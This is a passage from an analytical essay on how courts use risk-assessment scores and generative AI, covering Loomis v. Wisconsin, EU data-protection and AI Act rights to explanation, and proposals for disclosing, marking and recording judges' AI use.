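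Loomis also argued that the scores described groups rather than him, and that the program took gender into account. The court accepted that COMPAS cannot pick out a particular high-risk individual, but thought group data could still help a judge who weighed it with everything else. It found that using gender made the predictions more accurate, because men and women reoffend at different rates. It also found that Loomis had not shown that Horne relied on gender.

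The court then set conditions for future cases. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the scores may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether the person can safely live in the community under supervision. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any background report with COMPAS scores must state these limits and should warn the judge that:

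- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid revealing how it calculates the scores.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- The program compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
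- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that a judge may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's relevance, strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also complained that her colleagues had refused to let Northpointe file a brief about COMPAS, even though they could get few answers from the lawyers about how it worked.

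Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to take the case. The state's *Brief in Opposition* (Schimel and Tseytlin, 2017) framed the issue as whether a court may consider a risk assessment without basing the sentence on it. This wording presupposed that Horne had not based the sentence on the scores, which nobody could prove. The Court declined to hear the case.

### What the judge's assurance can prove

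Horne's statement that the scores made no difference is weak evidence, though it may well be true. He made it when the sentence he had imposed was being challenged, he could not repeat the sentencing without the scores in mind, and they may have anchored his judgment without his noticing. At the original hearing, he had named the risk assessment among his grounds for ruling out probation. The Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that he had given it "little or no weight", which is hard to reconcile with what he said then.

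The rest of the record supports Horne better than his own assurance does. COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history, and Horne had that history in front of him, including at least five returns to custody while on parole. He also disbelieved Loomis's account of the shooting and regarded the dropped charges as a serious aggravating factor. Abrahamson cited a study in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests performed as well as COMPAS. A judge who knew those facts about Loomis could easily have reached the same view of his risk without COMPAS.

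This makes it quite likely that Horne would have refused probation anyway. Probation is a yes-or-no question, and the evidence pointed strongly against it. But Horne could have chosen many different prison terms, and three high scores might have added six months without his noticing. "Exactly the same" is therefore much more believable about the refusal of probation than about the length of the sentence.

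The court also noted that Loomis's lawyer would not have challenged the same sentence if Horne had never mentioned COMPAS. That shows the sentence was justifiable without the scores, but not that Horne would have chosen it without them. The duty to state independent factors has the same weakness, because a judge swayed by the score can usually find enough in a long criminal record to comply.

Roggensack's distinction between considering the score and relying on it does not solve the problem either. There is little point in considering a factor that can never change the outcome, and when it does change the outcome, the judge has relied on it. Her rule would be easier to apply if it only prohibited treating the score as sufficient by itself. A judge could then let the score decide a close case, but would have to say so.

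Wisconsin requires the defendant to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the judge actually relied on an improper factor, so the defendant loses when that evidence doesn't exist. In the court's defence, if judges instead had to prove that a score had no influence, hardly any sentence that mentioned one could be upheld, because even the randomised trial in Dane County left a very wide range of estimates for the score's influence on a single harsh order.

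### A right to explanation in data protection law

European law approaches the problem through the rights of the person a machine has assessed. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, for instance where a national law authorises the decision and provides safeguards.

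A ruling that a judge has really considered does not meet the second condition. Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, the judge's involvement must be more than a formality, and the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the result. A judge always has that authority, so a litigant would have to show that the judge had rubber-stamped the output, and would usually need information about the machine's role to do so.

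The Court of Justice of the European Union opened another route in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but cited trade secrecy when she asked which elements it used and how it weighted them. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

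The court ruled on 7 December 2023 that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If the court had read "automated decision" more narrowly, neither SCHUFA nor the bank would have had to explain the score properly, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

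The same reasoning could apply to a risk score that an outside company supplies to a court. It depends on how strongly the recipient draws on the score, and the court in the bank case could use banks' general practice as evidence of that. General practice is far easier to establish than what influenced a judge in a single case. But judges may not follow scores closely enough for the reasoning to apply. In Dane County, they ordered cash bail in only about half of the cases where the formula recommended it. The GDPR also doesn't govern criminal prosecutions, for which the EU has a separate directive, so the reasoning matters mostly in civil and administrative cases.

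If Article 22 does apply, the person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The Court of Justice of the European Union held this on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment, but the credit firm later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good.

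Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the firm considered some of the information a trade secret, it had to hand it to the authority or court, which would decide how much she could see. In *Loomis*, neither the defendant nor the judges saw how COMPAS weighed the facts.

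The court asked for what was "actually applied", a kind of candour about machines that the looser view does not demand of judges. But the right covers only how the program reached its result. With that right, Loomis might have learned that three fewer arrests would have lowered his score, without learning whether a lower score would have shortened his sentence.

### The AI Act and its new dates

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an organisation or official makes on the basis of a high-risk AI system's output. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and they consider those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision does not have to be fully automated, so a ruling that a judge bases partly on a system's output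 can qualify.

The system must be high-risk, though. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, and its point 8(a) covers systems intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to the facts. A drafting tool built for courts should fit this description. An ordinary chatbot, which is probably what a judge working alone would use, may not, because its maker did not intend it for judges. It is also unclear whether a tool that only finds precedents qualifies or whether it must also help apply the law. Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, are not high-risk. A provider can also conclude that its own system poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. The European Commission has drafted guidelines on the classification, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, and these may settle some of the doubts.

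Article 50(4) covers AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, which could include court rulings. Whoever uses the AI must disclose that a machine generated the text, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A judge who signs a ruling takes responsibility for it, so the exception will usually apply if the judge has read the draft. The Act does not specify how thorough the review must be. A quick spelling check might count, but pasting in a chatbot's answer with its introductory line, as Richeri did, should not.

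The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed much of the AI Act in July 2026, a few days before it was due to apply. According to COBALT, another law firm, the duties in Article 50 were unaffected and have applied since 2 August 2026. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 113*, which sets the timetable, the main rules on the high-risk systems in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027.

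Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, but the rule that makes a court's drafting tool high-risk is postponed until December 2027. The most natural reading is that the right can't help anyone until then, because there are no high-risk systems for it to cover. A litigant could argue that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III and so does not depend on the postponed rule. The timetable does not expressly rule this out, but relying on that argument would be risky.

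### What judges could add to their reasons

Victoria Hendrickx, a doctoral researcher at KU Leuven in Belgium, considers these European rights inadequate for court rulings, partly because only the people affected can use them, even though rulings matter to everyone. She has explored a broader duty for judges to explain their use of AI in the ruling itself. They would give what she calls pragmatic reasons, about how they used the machine, and technical reasons, about how it works. They would not have to reveal all their motives.

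Her pragmatic list is long, and some of its items are much easier to verify than others.

| What the judge would state | How someone else could check it |
|---|---|
| Which tool and version, and whether it is proprietary | Court records |
| Its known limits, biases and errors | Published tests |
| At what stage the judge used it | Dated records of use |
| Why the judge chose it | Mostly the judge's word |
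| How far the judge adopted the output | Comparing the output with the ruling |
| Whether it changed the judge's first assessment | The judge's word, or a note made beforehand |
| How the judge verified the output | Notes or corrections, if the judge kept them |
| For text generators, the prompts and the passages based on the output | The saved session |
| Whether the judge has had training | Training records |

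Under her proposal, the technical reasons would always include a general account of how the system works and, where necessary, an explanation of the particular output. She raises serious objections to this proposal and leaves open whether courts should adopt it. One is that judges are not engineers, and a training course will not enable them to explain a complex model. Another is that current methods for explaining AI only approximate what a model did, and these approximations can be inconsistent from one input to the next.

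How much these two objections matter depends on the tool. A judge could accurately describe the simple formula used in Dane County in a paragraph and identify which fact raised the score. With a text generator, the objections seem decisive. A judge asked to explain why a chatbot's output favoured the tenant could only repeat the developer's general description or an unreliable explanation generated by the chatbot. A false explanation would be worse than none because a litigant might waste an appeal on it.

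It would make more sense for a court's technical staff to write the general account once, with test results, and for judges to refer to it. This would also ease another of Hendrickx's worries, that the duty would shift the burden of explaining a product from its seller to the judge who uses it.

Her remaining objections apply to the pragmatic reasons too. Writing detailed explanations may take as much time as the software saved, and readers may miss the important point in a longer ruling. Disclosing more could also lead to more appeals. These are good arguments for keeping the explanation in proportion to the program's role in the ruling. A judge who used a program to fix commas could say so in one sentence, but a judge who asked it which side should win owes the parties a much fuller explanation.

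She doubts that judges should have to say whether they would have decided differently without AI, since the question is hard to answer and may not make them think more critically. *Loomis* supports her doubt. But her list includes a more modest question, whether the tool changed the judge's initial assessment. A judge who has written that assessment down can answer this question fairly well.

### A bail ruling with pragmatic reasons

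An invented judge deciding whether to release a defendant, Ms Varga, until her trial could cover most of the list in one paragraph:

> I read the file before opening the risk score and noted that I would release Ms Varga on her written promise to return. I then opened the score, which came from version 3 of a commercial program that this court asks judges to consult. The program rated her risk of missing court at 5 out of 6. It counts missed court dates but not the reasons for them, and nobody has tested it in this county. I checked its data against the file and found that Ms Varga was in hospital on one of her two missed dates. I still release her on her promise, but because of the score I also require her to telephone the court each week, which I had not planned. After deciding, I had a text generator shorten my summary of the charge in paragraph 2, and I checked the shortened version against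 the file. I did not use the generator for any other paragraph. I attach my first note, the score sheet and the text generator's session.

The paragraph gives both sides something definite to dispute. Ms Varga's lawyer can argue that the weekly call is based on a score inflated by a hospital stay, and the prosecutor can argue that the judge dismissed a high score too easily. Neither has to guess whether the score affected the order, because the judge has identified which condition was added because of it.

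The reader still has to trust the judge to some extent, because the judge may have glanced at the score before writing the note, or used a second chatbot without mentioning it. If courts made such paragraphs compulsory, some judges would probably copy them from a template or have a text generator write them. The attachments are therefore better evidence than the judge's description of them, provided that the note and the session have dates the judge could not have changed afterwards.

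## Disclosure, marking and records

Ms Varga's judge disclosed two decision aids, named the one paragraph that a text generator had shortened, and attached the saved session. These three steps give a reader different information, though courts and their critics tend to call them all transparency. Disclosure means telling the parties or the public that a judge used a decision aid, and for what. Marking shows which passages came from the aid. A record preserves what the judge asked, what the machine returned and what the judge did next, so that someone else can check.

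Suppose a ruling's only disclosure is a closing sentence that reads "The court used an AI assistant in preparing this ruling." The losing party learns that a machine might have written some of the words, but not which words, whether the machine changed the outcome, or whether the judge thought the case through. The disclosure still gives them a reason to ask. In Esquel, people asked only because the judge had failed to delete one line.

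Marking shows which words a machine wrote, provided the judge marks honestly, and a detector can offer a rough check. But marking is a poor guide to how much the machine influenced the ruling. A judge who paraphrases a chatbot's argument has nothing to mark, yet would have to mark an entire ruling that a program only translated.

A record can show that the judge noted one view at nine o'clock, read a chatbot's answer at ten and signed an order at noon that departed from the earlier view. A single case rarely offers better evidence that the chatbot influenced the judge. A record can also show which pages the judge opened to check the answer, but not what the judge was thinking while they were open, so it gives only indirect evidence of independent judgment.

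### What current rules require

Recent rules on disclosure, marking and records differ widely. The *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), from the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ), give parties a right to know which elements of a ruling had AI assistance. Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) lets each judge decide whether to mention generative AI in a ruling, but its Resolution 615 of 2025 requires the court's internal system to record the use automatically. Quebec's courts adopted joint guidelines on 31 August 2026. The Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* tell judges not to have AI formulate reasons, but do not require them to disclose any use of it.

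| Rules | What the judge must tell the parties | What the court must record | Are prompts kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEPEJ (advice to European courts) | Which elements of the ruling AI assisted | Any use in decision-making, with detailed logs | Yes, if the logs cover users' interactions as advised |
| CNJ (Brazil) | Nothing, unless the judge chooses to | That a judge used generative AI to help draft a ruling | Not necessarily; suppliers must make it possible to delete or not store them |
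| Cour supérieure du Québec (recommendations to judges) | Nothing | Nothing; an optional checklist asks whether the judge kept a trace of earlier analysis | No rule |

The European right is the broadest, but "elements" is vague. A judge who rewrites a chatbot's argument would have to report it if "elements" means findings and conclusions, but not if it means passages. Reading it as findings and conclusions is more useful to a losing party, who usually cares more about where an argument came from than about who phrased it. The guidelines also leave unclear whether the judge must disclose this in the ruling or only when asked.

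Brazil's system relies on the internal record. Moreira Junior, in *Transparência qualificada e uso ético da inteligência artificial no Judiciário*, defends it as a proportionate compromise, because the court must keep the record and people with a legitimate interest can ask to see it. But a party has little reason to ask if the ruling doesn't mention AI. The record must show that the judge used AI, but the prompts may be gone by the time anyone asks, because the resolution treats their deletion as a privacy safeguard. A court could protect privacy and still preserve the prompts by making the supplier delete its copy and keeping one itself.

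Brazilian judges may also subscribe privately to an AI tool when their court offers no suitable one. They must then tell their court about their use, but the court's system can't automatically record what they do in outside software. IAB (2026), an institute of Brazilian lawyers, adds that judges face no sanction even for skipping the human review that the rules require.

Quebec's approach has some logic, since a litigant may not need to hear about AI that never contributes to the reasons. But the same guidelines allow a judge to consider using AI for chronologies and purely descriptive summaries of testimony, and to put a checked version into the descriptive part of a ruling. A summary that leaves out a phone call can do as much damage as a bad argument. The guidelines are also only recommendations, according to Cour supérieure du Québec's *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative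 par les juges* (2026), so litigants can't assume that every judge follows them.

The Canadian lawyer Lee objects that, without disclosure, an invented citation is the only reliable sign of AI use, so lawyers have to check every reference in every ruling. In March 2026, the newspaper *La Presse* reported that a Quebec judge had used AI to write a decision that cited nonexistent cases.

The most useful part of the Quebec document may be its optional checklist. Judges can use it to check whether they worked out their own analysis before consulting the tool, kept a trace of that analysis, and could disclose their use of AI without harming public confidence. A judge who can answer yes to all three questions already has much of what a record needs. However, the checklist has no legal force, and nobody collects the answers.

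Other courts make general statements to the public rather than informing the parties in each case. Canada's Federal Court has undertaken not to use AI to make rulings without first consulting the public, according to Canadian Lawyer. The promise does not cover everything a machine might write. Law360's *Federal Court mandates AI usage disclosure* reports that the court's interim principles of December 2023 included a plan to test AI translation of its decisions, supervised by language specialists. In Australia, the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* quotes the Supreme Court of Victoria's guidelines, which state that AI is not presently used for decisions or to prepare reasons. Such a statement is valuable if it is true of every judge and clerk, but a litigant cannot test it in a particular case.

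In England and Wales, judges generally need not describe the research or preparation behind a judgment. Their current guidance on AI dates from 31 October 2025 and replaced a version issued that April, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *The Latest Judicial Guidance on AI* (2025). UNESCO's guidelines for courts worldwide include periodic assessments of how judges use AI, according to Marval's *UNESCO Sets Guidelines for AI Use in Courts*. Such assessments could reveal a court's habits, but would rarely help someone who wants to know about one ruling.

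Paraguay's Supreme Court requires disclosure when AI tools influence judicial processes, according to Digital Watch's *Paraguay introduces AI rules for courts with UNESCO support*. Influence is an awkward basis for a duty to disclose because it is hard to establish. A judge may sincerely but mistakenly believe that an AI summary made no difference, and even a randomised trial leaves great uncertainty about single cases. Judges can report much more reliably whether they opened the program.

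Some judges can't say whether they used generative AI, because they may be using it without realising it, as the Canadian Judicial Council (2024) warned. Law clerks' use of AI is another gap, because only three courts told Canadian Lawyer that they had rules on it.

### Two judges who volunteered

*VP Evans v HMRC*, from August 2025, is a good example of a short and useful disclosure. Judge Christopher McNall had to settle a procedural question in a dispute between taxpayers and the British tax authority, based on the written submissions alone. The legal researcher Charlotin, who keeps a database of cases involving generative AI, records that the judge used it to summarise submissions. McNall wrote in the decision that he had treated the AI summaries as first drafts and checked them, had not used AI for legal research, and had weighed the arguments himself.

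This showed the parties where to look for errors. Each side had written its own submissions and could easily compare them with the tribunal's summary. If the summary had left out an argument, the party who made it would probably have been the first to notice. The parties had to take McNall's word that he had done the weighing himself, but he had chosen a suitable case, in which he did not have to assess any witness's honesty.

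Kevin Newsom, an American federal appeals judge, went further in 2024, when chatbots were still a novelty in court opinions. He described his queries in two concurrences, which are separate opinions by a judge who agrees with the outcome. The first was in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*, where one issue was whether a landscaper's installation of an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under his insurance policy. Newsom asked ChatGPT, and also Google's Bard, about the ordinary meaning of the word and whether installing such a trampoline would qualify. According to both chatbots' answers, it could, but the court decided the case on another ground.

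In the second case, *United States v. Deleon*, a robber had pointed a gun at a cashier, and the sentence depended partly on whether he had "physically restrained" the victim. Newsom put the question of what that phrase ordinarily means to three chatbots, ten times each. The wording of the answers varied, but they had a common core. He called the exercise a "mini-experiment", a phrase quoted by Browning (2025), in *The Dawn of the “AI Judge”?*

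Because Newsom described the questions, readers can argue with them. Someone might object that a phrase in a sentencing rule has a technical meaning that asking about ordinary usage would not reveal. Repeating the question also showed how stable the answers were, which a single reply could not have done. But his openness carried little risk because neither outcome depended on the chatbots, and it would take more courage to publish a query that had decided a case.

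Newsom's first experiment also shows why a record needs the answers as well as the questions. Google had renamed Bard before the concurrence came out, and companies regularly replace the models behind their chatbots, so anyone who types in his question today is using a different program.

Other judges have also disclosed using AI. Charlotin lists a 2024 case in which an Indian court said it had used Google and ChatGPT to find factual details that a lawyer had failed to supply. In a 2025 dissent, a judge in Washington, D.C., asked ChatGPT about the danger to a dog in a hot car and then, for comparison, about a dog in cold weather. Judges who disclose their use are probably more careful than average, or at least more confident that their methods will look respectable, so their practice is weak evidence of how judges use AI when they don't disclose it.

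A compulsory notice would cover the others, but it could quickly become boilerplate. Suppose judges on some court use AI in 60% of their rulings, and the court prints "AI tools may have assisted in preparing this ruling" on all of them. A reader who sees the notice still knows only that there is a 60% chance the judge used AI. If the notice appeared on all the rulings that involved AI and no others, readers could tell which ones those were. McNall avoided this problem in his statement by specifying what he had used AI for, how he had checked the output, and what he had not used it for. Courts could require those details, but judges in a hurry would soon use a template for them too.

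### Why records may matter more than explanations

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021), Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh argue that much of the debate about automated decisions focuses too narrowly on explaining a model's output. A decision made with software results from a whole process, in which people choose the system, build and test it, feed it data, and act on the result. An explanation of the model covers only one part of that process, and the mistake may lie in another.

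Cobbe and her co-authors take their alternative from judicial review, the procedure by which courts examine decisions of public bodies. A court reviewing a decision to refuse a licence looks at what information the official had, what rules applied and what steps the official took. It can do this without a theory of how the official's brain works. The researchers want organisations to choose and keep records at each stage of an automated process so that a reviewer can assess the process in the same way. They call this reviewability.

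Their argument is about automated decisions in general, but it applies especially well to text generators in court. Explanations of a large language model's output are unreliable, but it is easy to save what the judge typed and what the model returned. CEPEJ's guidelines recommend detailed logs. They also advise courts to use only interpretable models that reveal their internal decision-making. Taken literally, that advice would rule out today's text generators, including those that CEPEJ, in the same guidelines, expects to help with drafting.

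The argument is weaker for risk scores. Eric Loomis had his COMPAS answers and scores, but to check how the program weighed his answers, he would have needed the formula or tests on many other defendants. Case records can show what a judge did with a machine's output, but a fault in the machine may not be detectable from any single record.

For a text generator, a record that allows reconstruction would need six things:

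- The tool and its version, along with any standing instructions the court has given it.
- Every prompt, with the documents the judge supplied.
- Every answer, including those the judge rejected.
- The judge's provisional view, written before opening the tool.
- The changes between the machine's text and the signed ruling.
- The checks the judge made, and against which documents.

This is narrower than Hendrickx's list of pragmatic reasons, and most of it requires no explanation from the judge. The rejected answers matter because a judge can keep asking until a chatbot agrees, and a file containing only the last answer would make it look as if the judge had asked a single, fair question. The court's system, rather than the judge, should date each entry, because a judge could otherwise backdate the provisional view.

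### One disputed finding

Suppose Mr Lind sues a roofer whose faulty repair let water into his house and caused $9,000 of damage. The roofer admits the fault but argues that Lind noticed the leak in early May, reported it only in June, and could have avoided a third of the cost by reporting it promptly. The judge awards Lind $6,000. Paragraph 18 of the ruling contains the finding that "the first complaint came on 14 June".

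Lind is indignant because he telephoned the roofer on 2 May. The roofer's own call log, on page 41 of the 62-page file, lists the call. The court's record shows how the judge reached paragraph 18.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 9:10 | The judge notes: "Roofer liable. Full $9,000 unless Lind sat on the leak. Check when he reported it." |
| 9:25 | The judge gives the court's text generator the whole file and asks: "When did Mr Lind first report the leak?" |
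| 9:26 | The program answers that he first reported it by email on 14 June, and cites page 55. |
| 9:31 | The judge opens page 55 for two minutes and opens no other page. |
| 9:50 | The judge types paragraph 18 and sets the award at $6,000. |
| 11:15 | The judge signs the ruling. |

The judge wrote paragraph 18, so marking would have left it unmarked and a detector should have found no AI text in it. A general disclosure that the judge had used AI to find information in the file would have helped Lind, but he would still have had to guess that the AI use concerned the date.

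The record is strong evidence that the program's answer led to the lower award. The judge had written that $9,000 was right unless Lind had reported the leak late, and reduced the sum within half an hour of reading the program's answer that he had. Without the program, Lind might still have received less than $9,000, because a tired judge reading 62 pages alone might also have missed one line in a call log.

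The record shows that the judge exercised some independent judgment, but the check was inadequate. Page 55 could confirm that Lind sent an email on 14 June, but not that he had never complained before, which the judge could establish only by looking at the rest of the file. The judge may have read page 41 on paper the previous evening and disbelieved it, which no computer log would show. But the ruling would then probably mention the call, and someone could ask the judge whether this happened.

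Lind can prove the mistake from page 41 alone, but the record shows how it happened. Courts presume that judges do their work, so a reader without the record might suppose that the judge had considered the call log and silently rejected it. The record makes that seem unlikely. Lind's complaint does not depend on why the model missed page 41, though that would interest the people who maintain the software.

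### Secrecy, cost and evasion

Many judges would hate to hand over the 9:10 note. Secrecy of deliberation protects the discussions and private work that lead to a ruling, so judges can try out a bad idea and drop it without having to defend every step. Chubut's highest court relied on this principle when it restored the Esquel conviction. In Quebec, the principle means that judges should not give a chatbot their draft judgments or their notes on a pending case.

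The principle is a good reason not to publish the whole record, but a weaker reason not to keep it. If a judge has typed a provisional view into a commercial chatbot, a software company may already have a copy. It would be strange if the company could store the text but no court could ever look at it.

Sealing the record would preserve most of the benefits of secrecy. The court's system would store the record, and a judge not involved in the case would open it only if a party identified a particular finding and gave a reason to doubt it. That judge could then release only the entries on that finding. Lind would see the question about the date and the answer, but not the original judge's remarks on his manners as a witness. The reviewing judge might read the provisional view without passing it on.

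Prompts are harder to separate from deliberation than answers are. A prompt such as "Draft reasons for rejecting this objection" reveals what the judge had decided, and when. A judge who expects the losing side to read every discarded suggestion may find it safer to follow the machine than to explain departing from it. CEPEJ guards against this by providing that judges need not justify departing from an AI system's proposals. Any rule that gives parties access to these records would need the same protection.

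A session that fills 20 pages takes up roughly 60 kilobytes as plain text, so 100,000 of them would need about 6 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary phone. The main constraint is the judge's time. In Río Negro's routine debt cases, requiring judges to write a provisional view for each ruling would use up much of the time the software saves. An automatic log is enough for those cases. A note beforehand is justified when the facts are in dispute or someone could go to prison.

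A trial in Quebec shows that courts can collect some of this information without any work by judges. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) describes how 22 volunteer judges used nine specialised assistants between December 2025 and March 2026. The platform counted their sessions automatically, including 479 with the writing assistant, and hid each judge's conversations from the other users, so the court could measure use without intruding on deliberations. But the court can't tell from a session count whether an assistant affected a particular finding, and the trial excluded the final drafting of judgments.

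A stricter system might also lead judges to avoid it. A judge who dislikes the log can use a chatbot on a personal phone without the court detecting it, so a record can prove that a judge used one tool but can't rule out the use of others. Courts can reduce the temptation by providing a tool as good as the commercial ones and keeping the records sealed. They could also require judges to confirm that the record is complete, so that a judge who left something out would at least be making a false statement.

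### What the public thinks

Some judges worry that disclosing the use of AI will reduce public trust in the courts. The research so far gives some support for this worry, although most of it is about the use of AI rather than its disclosure.

In May and June 2021, researchers asked 269 people in Lithuania how much automation would produce the fairest verdicts, on a five-point scale from fully manual to fully automated. The question covered four stages of judging: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision and carrying it out, for instance by writing the ruling. For gathering information, 40% chose the middle option. For each of the other stages, only 17% to 21% did, and low automation was the most popular answer. Lawyers were more sceptical than other people about automating the last stage, by about 0.3 points.

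The researchers recruited respondents through a legal news site, Facebook groups and personal contacts, so the sample was not random. The respondents also answered before ChatGPT existed, so few can have been thinking of a modern text generator. Their answers are still interesting because they were happier to let a machine find the documents than carry out the decision, which runs against a common view among courts that writing is the harmless part.

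Zhang and Xu (2025), in *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making*, cite a newer experiment by Fine and others in which 1,800 participants clearly preferred judges who relied on their expertise alone to judges who used AI. Zhang and Xu also report that trust in the judicial system "drops to 35%", but this figure comes from a survey of confidence in courts generally and does not measure an effect of AI.

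In an earlier study, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found that people viewed mixed decisions more favourably. They asked people about decisions on policing, school admissions and refugees, made with different amounts of automation. People considered fully automated decisions the least fair, but they also had doubts about purely human ones and rated automation with strong human involvement more highly. None of those decisions was a court ruling, which may partly explain the difference from Fine's result.

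If people trust a judge less after learning that the judge used AI, a court can protect its reputation by keeping quiet, but only until someone discovers the use, for example by finding a chatbot's cover note in a conviction. The Lithuanian answers suggest that it is better to be specific. "I used a program to find the emails about the leak" describes a use that many people accept, whereas "AI assisted with this ruling" lets them imagine that AI chose the winner. Researchers could easily test whether specific notices preserve more trust by giving people the same ruling with no notice, a vague one or a detailed one, and telling a fourth group that a journalist later uncovered the judge's use of AI.

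## Who answers for a mistake in a shared ruling

Mr Lind lost $3,000 because a program missed a telephone call and the judge did not look for it. A successful appeal would get him the money, but it would not necessarily get him an explanation or stop the same thing from happening to the next litigant.

### What accountability means

Accountability is an identifiable person's duty to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. A judge who tells friends about a mistake is not accountable to them, because they cannot impose consequences. If a government removes a judge without asking questions, the judge has suffered a consequence but has not had to explain anything. *AI Accountability in Judicial Proceedings* (Contini, Ontanu and Velicogna, 2024) describes accountability more loosely, as an obligation to inform a third party about one's conduct and justify it. That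 description leaves out consequences, which are often the weak part of a judge's accountability.

People also use "responsibility" for causing a result, deserving blame for it and being liable for it. The program's answer and the judge's failure to read page 41 both helped cause Lind's loss. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility measures only this causal contribution. Blame depends on what someone knew and could have done. The judge deserves some blame for checking inadequately, but the program deserves no more than the leaking roof does. Liability means the law makes someone pay, and in the United States Lind would have almost no chance of making anyone pay for the judge's error.

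A judge can be accountable without deserving blame. If a clerk lies to a careful judge about where a paragraph came from, the judge still has to explain the ruling, even though the clerk is at fault.

### Many hands, a gap and a crumple zone

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is difficult, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for it. One traditional answer is to hold the person at the top responsible for everything. Another is to hold the whole group responsible, which in practice can mean that nobody is held responsible. Thompson rejected both and proposed asking what each official had contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excused it.

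People are normally responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee its behaviour and control it. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that nobody has enough control over a machine that keeps learning while in use. Its maker and operator cannot predict what it will do, so he concluded that it would be unfair to hold either of them responsible, and that nobody else could be.

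In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish was more worried that the wrong person would be blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that in an automated system the nearest human can similarly absorb the blame, despite having had little control, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her examples was the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control.

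Matthias's responsibility gap doesn't apply well to a judge who could have rejected the output. The judge can't predict what a chatbot will write, but doesn't need to, because a draft has no legal effect until the judge adopts it. Elish's moral crumple zone applies when the judge is formally allowed to reject the output but can't do so in practice. A judge who has 20 minutes per case and a score from a secret formula could take the blame for an error that the court's managers had made almost inevitable.

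Contini and his co-authors offer a good test for telling these situations apart: whether the judge can compare the output with the input. In many Italian courts, judges dictate the minutes of a hearing to speech-recognition software, and the lawyers and parties can watch the text appear on a second screen and correct it. Nobody in the room can explain how the software works, but this hardly matters because everyone heard what the judge said. A judge can't check a prediction of reoffending this way. Contini and his colleagues conclude that the judge alone is then accountable for a system that cannot itself be held to account.

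A chatbot's draft falls between these examples. Checking whether a cited case exists takes a minute, but checking that a summary omits nothing important may mean reading the whole file. Thompson's "many hands" usually best describes how such a draft becomes a ruling, because an intern may have prompted the chatbot, a clerk may have edited the result, and someone else may have posted it for a judge who barely looked at it.

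Ordinary people seem willing to blame a machine. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), by Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha, reports two experiments with 200 participants each, using descriptions of bail decisions adapted from real cases. Participants blamed an AI system about as much as a human for the same task. They assigned more forward-looking responsibility, such as duties to fulfil, to the human. They expected both to justify their decisions, whether they had made the decision or only given advice. A software company could therefore attract some public anger after a bad ruling. But the participants had no power over anyone, so their blame does not amount to accountability.

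### The judge's signature

The claim that unclear attribution undermines accountability rests on an argument with two premises:

1. To call someone to account for a mistake, one has to know what that person did.
2. If nobody can trace how a judge and a machine produced a ruling, nobody outside the judge's office can know what the judge did.

It follows that nobody can call the judge to account for a mistake in such a ruling.

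Many lawyers would say the judge answers for the whole ruling because the judge signed it. Shira Scheindlin, a former federal judge in New York, agrees in ABA Journal's *Who—or what—is to blame for 2 federal judges' error-filled withdrawn opinions?*. She explains that most judges tell a clerk how they want to rule and then edit the clerk's draft, often heavily, but she still holds the judge responsible for the final opinion.

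This objection is strong because it doesn't require anyone to reconstruct what happened, and it gives judges a reason to be careful with every draft, whoever or whatever wrote it. It also shows a flaw in the first premise. People often demand an explanation because they don't know what someone did, so the demand can't depend on already knowing.

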